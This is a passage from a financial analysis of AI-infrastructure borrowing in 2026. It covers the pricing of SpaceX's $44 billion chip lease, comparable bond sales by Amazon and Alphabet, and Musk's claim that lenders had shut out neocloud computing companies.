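The lease's interest rate is therefore between the rates on SpaceX's investment-grade bonds and on its older, more expensive financing. It is high for a company with SpaceX's ratings, but fairly low by the standards of Musk's AI businesses a year earlier.

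The right to repay early also affects these comparisons. Bridge loans are usually cheap to repay early, and The Next Web reports that SpaceX could prepay this one at any time. Investors normally want a higher yield on debt that the borrower can repay early at little cost, because they lose a good investment if the borrower repays when interest rates fall. SpaceX's lease requires a make-whole payment that protects its lenders against this loss, so early repayment doesn't explain the high rate.

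### Who wanted the debt and who had doubts

The three anchor investors haven't publicly explained why they committed money in October, but a yield of around 8% on A3-rated notes is attractive to any investor who trusts the rating.

No investor has said publicly that it turned down the chip debt. Pimco was still considering buying some of it on 23 October, and its decision never became public. Apart from CreditSights' account of its clients' doubts, the best evidence of what sceptics thought in the autumn is what investors said in June.

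The most common reason was that lenders don't share in SpaceX's successes. "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't," said Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management. If Starship or orbital data centres succeed, shareholders could make several times their money, while lenders would get only their interest and principal. If those projects fail, both groups can lose. SpaceX can therefore have to pay a wide spread even though it is worth nearly $2 trillion.

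Others questioned how long the cash would last. According to Outlook Business, Ross Pamphilon of Impax told Bloomberg that SpaceX's credit depended largely on Starlink's growth and whether the AI business could support itself before SpaceX used up its equity. Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence expected the company to need more debt, a prediction the chip deal soon confirmed.

Brett Kozlowski of GW&K Investment Management called SpaceX a "trust me" story and said investors would have to put up with noisy headlines even if the company did well. That noise seems a weaker reason to demand a high yield on a five-year lease, since a lender that holds its notes to maturity can ignore most headlines. It matters more to funds that must report the market value of their holdings every day.

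Supporters could point to SpaceX's $100.8 billion in cash on 19 June and its ability to cut spending or sell shares. More investors accepted those arguments for short loans than for long ones. In June, demand was strongest for the five-year bonds and fell off most for the 20-year and 30-year bonds. Because SpaceX repays principal on the chip notes every quarter, they have the length investors had liked best, which makes their rate even harder to explain by doubts about SpaceX alone.

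### Strong demand or reluctance

By October, the parties had reopened the pricing, and the yields lenders expected were already well above June's. Reuters still reported an oversubscribed sale in November. Both accounts can be true, because investors can compete for a deal that they would refuse at a different price.

The evidence that lenders were reluctant is that they obtained the 15% upfront payment, which wasn't in the commitment letter, and probably also a somewhat higher yield than DiMauro and Hoffman had reported. A borrower with plenty of willing lenders usually gets better terms as a sale goes on. In June, for example, SpaceX's banks raised the size of the bond sale by $5 billion and cut the spread.

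SpaceX may instead have offered the upfront payment because it wanted more equipment, and lenders may have asked for more yield because investors across the market had become more nervous. But Bloomberg's sources said the volatility had led the parties to revisit the deal's price, so at least some lenders were no longer content with the earlier one.

The evidence of strong demand has limits. "Oversubscribed" means only that orders exceeded the amount on offer, and the firms didn't say by how much. Apollo and Goldman arranged the sale, so they had an interest in making it sound successful. Some of the demand also came from anchors who had committed weeks before. Still, the firms sold about $44 billion of notes in an uneasy market, about $4 billion more than originally planned, and they couldn't have done that without a lot of real buyers.

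Investors were probably reluctant at the first price, then keen once the notes offered around 8% and SpaceX had agreed to put in its own money. This is more believable given what happened in June, when a quarter-point cut on the 10-year bonds coincided with the loss of $17 billion of orders. A similar cut in November could have turned an oversubscribed sale into one that only just sold out.

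## The October borrowing wave and the companies that struggled to borrow

In early October, Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies, and Oracle, a software company with a large cloud business, wanted billions of dollars of chip debt at the same time as SpaceX, according to *SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle All Want Billions in AI Chip Debt* (Ehsan, 2026). Amazon had sold bonds in September, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold three sets in November. But Musk said on 25 October that companies without much revenue outside AI data centres could hardly borrow at all.

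### What Amazon and Alphabet sold

Amazon's first sterling bond sale, in September, raised £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion), more than the company had initially expected, according to KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Final orders came to about £10.65 billion. Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026) noted that orders had been higher before the final pricing, as they were for SpaceX's bonds in June.

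Alphabet opened a seven-part sale of euro bonds on 2 November. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) put the sale at €6 billion and the orders at more than €17 billion. Ten days later, Alphabet priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the terms. Alphabet raised C$6 billion in a four-part sale on 20 November (*Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

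Amazon returned to the bond market on 2 December with a $13 billion sale of convertible bonds, its first since the dot-com era (EconoTimes, *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure*, 2026). A convertible bond pays interest, and its holder can exchange it for shares at a set price. Lenders accept a lower interest rate in return for a chance to profit if the shares rise. One investor complained that this chance was missing from SpaceX's bonds in June.

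| Date (2026) | Borrower | Amount | Time to maturity | Annual rate | Orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | Amazon | £4.25 billion ($5.8 billion) | 3 to 19 years | 5.2% to 6.7% | 2.5 times the amount |
| 2 November | Alphabet | €6 billion (about $7 billion) | Not reported | Not reported | More than 2.8 times |
| 12 November | Alphabet | Not reported (Hong Kong and Singapore dollars) | 2 to 30 years | 2.5% to 5.2% | About $5 billion early in the sale |
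| 19–20 November | SpaceX's lessor | About $44 billion | About 5 years, in instalments | 8.28% in SpaceX's lease | More than the amount |
| 20 November | Alphabet | C$6 billion ($4.2 billion) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 December | Amazon | $13 billion, convertible | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Most of these rates are not directly comparable because interest rates differ between currencies. Amazon's longest sterling bonds seem to yield about as much as SpaceX's 30-year dollar bonds did in June, though Amazon is a much safer borrower.

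The Hong Kong bonds offer the best comparison. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so its interest rates usually stay fairly close to American ones. Alphabet's five-year Hong Kong bonds yield 4.70%, about 3.6 percentage points less than SpaceX pays on its lease. At roughly $1.1 billion per point, SpaceX will pay almost $4 billion more interest than it would at Alphabet's rate. (This is a rough figure, since the lease rate may include fees and SpaceX repays principal every quarter.)

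The sales also differ in what the money is for. Amazon named debt repayment and AI infrastructure among its general corporate purposes. Alphabet described the use of the money from its Canadian sale in similarly broad terms, according to The News International's *Alphabet raises $4.19 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Both companies can spend the money on something else if demand for AI disappoints, but SpaceX's lessor can spend its $44 billion only on the chips and related equipment.

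Ehsan objected that the chips would be obsolete before the loans matured. The objection applies more clearly to Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds than to SpaceX's lease, since chips bought in 2026 are unlikely to be worth much when Alphabet's 30-year Singapore bonds mature. But Alphabet will repay those bonds from its whole business, so its lenders have little reason to care how long the chips last. Saturn's lenders have more reason to care, which is partly why they get their principal back within about five years.

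### Why they borrowed in so many currencies

SpaceX's deal was larger than all the other sales in the table with a reported size combined, which total about $30 billion. Amazon had already sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in July, with peak demand of $62 billion, according to Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*. Alphabet sold the same amount in August, with demand of about $115 billion.

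Alphabet's August bond sale is a partial exception to the fall in demand that Apollo's chief economist described. Investors asked for 4.6 times what Alphabet was selling. But Dina (2026) reported in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* that the company had to pay higher yields. Alphabet also said it would sell bonds in the US twice a year from then on. A regular schedule lets investors plan for new supply.

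Selling bonds in other currencies reaches investors who can't or don't want to buy more dollar debt. Amazon's first euro bond sale, in March, raised €14.5 billion and set a record for the euro corporate bond market. Alphabet's 3 billion Swiss franc bond sale was the largest ever by a company in Switzerland. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026) quotes Shreena Dasani, a trader at Neuberger Berman, as saying the five largest technology companies issued more investment-grade euro debt in the first quarter than in all previous years combined.

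The market as a whole has changed less than that comparison suggests. Between the start of the year and Morningstar's article, the share of American companies in its eurozone corporate bond index rose only from 19.58% to 20.12%. European investors could probably absorb more of this debt.

A company that has already sold many ordinary bonds can look for buyers in another currency or offer a different kind of debt, such as SpaceX's lease. SpaceX had sold its first bonds only in June, and it needed far more money than Alphabet or Amazon raised in any one foreign currency that autumn.

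### How much AI companies borrowed in 2026

Totals for AI borrowing depend heavily on what they include. BofA Securities, Bank of America's investment bank, counted $121 billion of US corporate bonds from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2025 (The Standard, *Alphabets debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales*). By early August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had issued about $194 billion of debt (Prior, 2026, *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels*).

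Four companies had borrowed about 60% more in seven months than five companies did in all of 2025. The real increase may be smaller, because the 2026 figure probably includes bonds in foreign currencies, which BofA's 2025 figure may leave out.

Insider Monkey's *Big Tech Issued About $220 Billion of Bonds* gives a slightly higher figure. The difference is close to the $25 billion that Alphabet was preparing to borrow when Prior wrote, so the two totals are probably consistent. The headline of Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) gave a larger figure as early as May, which must cover more than these companies' 2026 bonds, perhaps data centre loans or debt from other borrowers.

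A rough minimum for AI borrowing this year is about $340 billion. That includes the $220 billion, about $30 billion from Amazon's and Alphabet's later sales, $25 billion from Nvidia's June bonds, $25 billion from SpaceX's June bonds and $44 billion from the chip notes. SpaceX, which had never sold a bond before June, accounts for a fifth of the total with its two deals. Its true share of AI borrowing is smaller, because this count leaves out many private loans and the bonds of smaller companies.

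### Companies that can pay from their own profits, and companies that can't

In June, Mahoning Matters' *SpaceX preparing AI bond offering* (2026) gave the usual explanation that Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle could borrow so easily because they were all highly profitable. Wall Street estimated that Nvidia would generate more than $200 billion of free cash flow in its financial year, while SpaceX had lost $4.28 billion in the first quarter.

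The finances of both SpaceX and Alphabet have changed since June. SpaceX made a $4.4 billion profit in the third quarter. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow fell further below zero, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Alphabet's capital spending reached $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the company expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the full year.

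Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, enough to cover roughly four-fifths of its planned capital spending for 2026. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA covered about 45% of its capital spending in the third quarter, and would cover only about 23% in the fourth if spending met the forecast and earnings stayed the same.

Alphabet has also raised more outside money than its capital spending for the first nine months of the year. According to its latest quarterly filing, it issued $45 billion of dollar notes and raised $35.8 billion in foreign currencies. Another $84.75 billion came from selling ordinary and preferred shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet has other bills to pay, such as dividends and maturing debt, but it could evidently go without new loans for a while.

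SpaceX is less able to delay borrowing. In June, analysts estimated that it would spend about $276 billion on capital projects over the next four years. In August, S&P forecast $495 billion for 2026 to 2028 alone. The two forecasts may define spending differently, but the size of the increase helps explain why lenders wanted a higher rate from SpaceX even as its profits improved.

Hoffman placed SpaceX between the mature technology companies and the AI start-ups. Oracle is arguably in the middle too. It has a profitable software business, but said in early 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year through debt and shares to build capacity for customers such as OpenAI and Meta. It had sold $25 billion of notes by early February and was looking for chip financing again in October.

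Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power, are the least able to fund their growth from their own income. In November 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest, expected revenue of just over $5 billion for the year and capital spending of $12 billion to $14 billion. Even with no other costs, that revenue would have covered only about 40% of its spending on equipment and buildings. A neocloud that wants to grow quickly therefore has to borrow or sell shares.

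### What Musk and Palihapitiya said

In his post of 25 October, Musk was replying to Chamath Palihapitiya, who had warned of construction delays and idle chips in 2027. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Debt Markets Have Shut Out AI 'Neoclouds'*, Palihapitiya also called neoclouds "disorganised and poorly capitalised", though he thought some were better than others, and expected penalties for outages to threaten operators.

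Musk answered "Pretty much" and wrote that over the previous few weeks debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for any company without substantial revenue independent of AI data centres. He said SpaceX was an exception because of its credit rating and its other businesses. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the more than 200 neoclouds, with some surviving "but not many". He said SpaceX would not buy any of them.

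Musk offered no data for these claims, as Kanchwala pointed out, and named no company that lenders had turned away. He probably heard a lot from lenders during SpaceX's negotiations, so he may well have known more than he published. But those lenders had a reason to describe the market as difficult, because doing so helped them ask SpaceX for a higher rate.

SpaceX also competes with neoclouds for customers, lenders and Nvidia's chips. A company that signs a three-year computing contract needs its supplier to stay in business, so Musk's prediction that most neoclouds will fail makes SpaceX look like the safer choice. Musk may be right, but this competition is a good reason to want evidence other than his word.

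Palihapitiya's interests are less clear. He said he owns a portfolio of "energised" land, meaning sites that already have a power supply. Neoclouds are potential tenants, which gives him some direct knowledge of their finances. He would benefit if AI companies concluded that powered land was scarce, but would lose tenants if the neoclouds failed.

### How a credit squeeze affects a neocloud

A neocloud typically first signs a customer to a multi-year contract. It then puts the contract and the GPUs into a subsidiary, which borrows most of the price of the chips. The lender releases the money as the equipment arrives, and the customer's payments repay the loan.

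A neocloud with $300 million of its own money could buy $1 billion of GPUs if a lender covered 70% of the cost, as CoreWeave's did in August. If lenders became nervous and would cover only 50%, it could buy $600 million worth. If they refused to lend, it could buy only $300 million worth.

A higher interest rate does less damage. Suppose the lender still provides $700 million but charges 12% instead of 7%. If the neocloud repays equal amounts of principal every month for four and a half years, the extra interest comes to about $80 million, or 8% of the price of the equipment. That could wipe out a thin profit margin, but the company would still have all its GPUs. Musk's claim was about whether neoclouds could get loans at all, and being unable to borrow would hurt them much more than paying a higher rate.

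A squeeze also takes time to affect companies. A neocloud with signed loan agreements can usually keep borrowing under them as long as it meets their conditions, and its existing customers keep paying. It gets into trouble when it has ordered chips without arranging the money, or when an old loan comes due and must be replaced. Musk's second post was about chips arriving in the first half of 2027, when companies that ordered equipment without committed financing would be most exposed.

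### How the claim compares with the autumn's deals

The period's best-known deals fit the pattern Musk described. Amazon and Alphabet, which both have large businesses outside AI, sold bonds without apparent difficulty. SpaceX also got its financing, but only after the parties reopened the pricing and it agreed to pay 15% of the cost upfront. If lenders were that careful with an investment-grade company holding about $90 billion of cash and securities, they were probably more careful with neoclouds.

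This is only indirect evidence, though. Amazon and Alphabet would be expected to raise money through big public bond sales, while a neocloud that borrows $200 million from a private credit fund may never announce it. A list of the autumn's largest deals would therefore look much the same whether small neoclouds were borrowing normally or not at all.

CoreWeave's August loan shows that a large neocloud could borrow to buy GPUs in the summer, at a rate that looks reasonable next to SpaceX's. But Musk was describing "the past few weeks" before 25 October, so the loan doesn't settle the matter either. That depends on whether CoreWeave, Nebius (an Amsterdam-based neocloud) and their smaller competitors could sign new loans after September, and on what terms.

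Musk's explanation of who can borrow also leaves out companies that don't have much revenue of their own but can sometimes borrow because lenders can rely on a large, profitable company. CoreWeave's March loan relied on payments from Meta, and Broadcom's backstop supported the $36 billion financing of chips for Anthropic, which has no major business outside AI. A neocloud with a long contract from a company like Meta may therefore still find a lender when one that rents GPUs to start-ups by the hour can't.

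For such a neocloud, the terms of the customer's contract matter as much as who the customer is. If the contract allowed an exit on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google do, a lender could rely on only about three months of payments. SpaceX can still borrow because its lenders have a claim on the whole company, but a neocloud with the same contracts would have much more trouble.

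SpaceX depends more on AI data centres than Musk's post implies. AI brought in 52% of its revenue in the third quarter. Its other businesses clearly help, but its cash and its ability to sell shares may have reassured lenders at least as much.

The claim that lenders had become much more selective is therefore believable. The known deals don't establish the stronger claim that financing was "almost entirely shut off", which is more likely to be true for small neoclouds with short contracts than for CoreWeave, Nebius and others with large customers.

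### Whether only a few neoclouds will survive

Stanciuc noted that Musk gave no timeframe for his forecast. Musk also didn't define survival. A neocloud's bankruptcy and its sale at a good price would both count as evidence for "death and consolidation", although the sale could be a success for its owners.

Companies also consolidate for reasons other than distress, and owners sometimes refuse. In 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, because it wanted to control the data centres it rented from the company and stop paying rent on them. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October because many thought the price was too low.

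By early December 2026, Musk's prediction was only six weeks old. Most neoclouds that lost access to new loans in October would still have been operating on existing cash and loans, so a lack of failures by then would be only weak evidence against it. A few failures wouldn't prove him right, because some of the more than 200 companies would probably fail in an ordinary year.

The number of companies that fail is also a poor measure of the disruption to customers. In a young industry with many small firms, most can disappear while the largest few keep most of the computing capacity. If 150 neoclouds failed but CoreWeave and Nebius kept growing, Musk's forecast would be correct and many customers would hardly notice.

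As long as computing power is scarce, a neocloud with working GPUs and electricity can find customers even if it can't borrow to expand. CoreWeave, for example, found customers for its returned H100s. Such a company can survive by growing more slowly, though its owners may make less money than they hoped.

Mass failures could also hurt SpaceX. When a neocloud goes bankrupt, someone buys its GPUs, often at a low price, and can then rent them out for less than competitors who paid full price. Similarly, in the early 2000s, new owners bought bankrupt telecoms companies' fibre-optic networks cheaply and cut prices. SpaceX would have fewer competitors but might face lower rental prices, while its own lease payments stayed the same. The chips that protect Saturn's lenders would also lose value.

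### How the November fall in AI shares affected borrowing

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in early November, a few days after Alphabet opened its euro sale, but the largest borrowers could still sell bonds. On 12 November, Alphabet's Hong Kong and Singapore bonds had about $5 billion of combined orders early in the day, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). That total somewhat overstates outside demand because it included orders from the banks arranging the sale. Apollo and Goldman enlarged the SpaceX sale a week later, and Alphabet's Canadian sale followed within a day.

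It's harder to say how much the fall in share prices raised borrowing costs. Alphabet's November bonds were in four currencies, so their yields don't show a trend. SpaceX's final rate was higher than the first October reports suggested, but the parties had reopened the pricing two weeks before shares fell.

A fall in share prices affects lenders because shareholders' money absorbs losses before theirs does. It also makes selling shares, the main alternative to borrowing, a more expensive way for a company to raise money. This is a fairly small problem for SpaceX, which could raise a lot of money by selling a small stake even at a much lower share price.

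Raising money is much harder for a neocloud that is small relative to what it wants to build. If it is worth $5 billion and needs $1 billion, it has to sell new shares equal to 20% of its market value. If its share price halves, the figure rises to 40%, and existing shareholders may refuse. Its shares and loans are also likely to become harder to sell at the same time, since both depend on what investors think of AI.

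Convertible bonds can help companies borrow in such a market. Large swings in a company's share price make the right to exchange the bond for shares more valuable, so even nervous investors may accept a low interest rate. CoreWeave and Nebius both sold convertible bonds in 2025. Amazon's December sale suggests that such bonds had become attractive to much larger companies too, though Amazon could easily have sold ordinary bonds.

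In December 2025, the Bank of England warned that, as AI companies borrowed more, a fall in their value could cause losses for lenders and make the financial system less stable. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

The November fall was only a mild test of that warning, because Alphabet and Amazon could have repaid their lenders even if their shares had fallen much further. Lenders to neoclouds are more exposed, because a single fall in demand for computing could reduce a neocloud's income, the resale value of its GPUs and its chances of raising money from shareholders. Some of the credit funds and insurers that bought SpaceX's notes probably also lend to neoclouds, so they could lose money on AI even if SpaceX pays every instalment on time.
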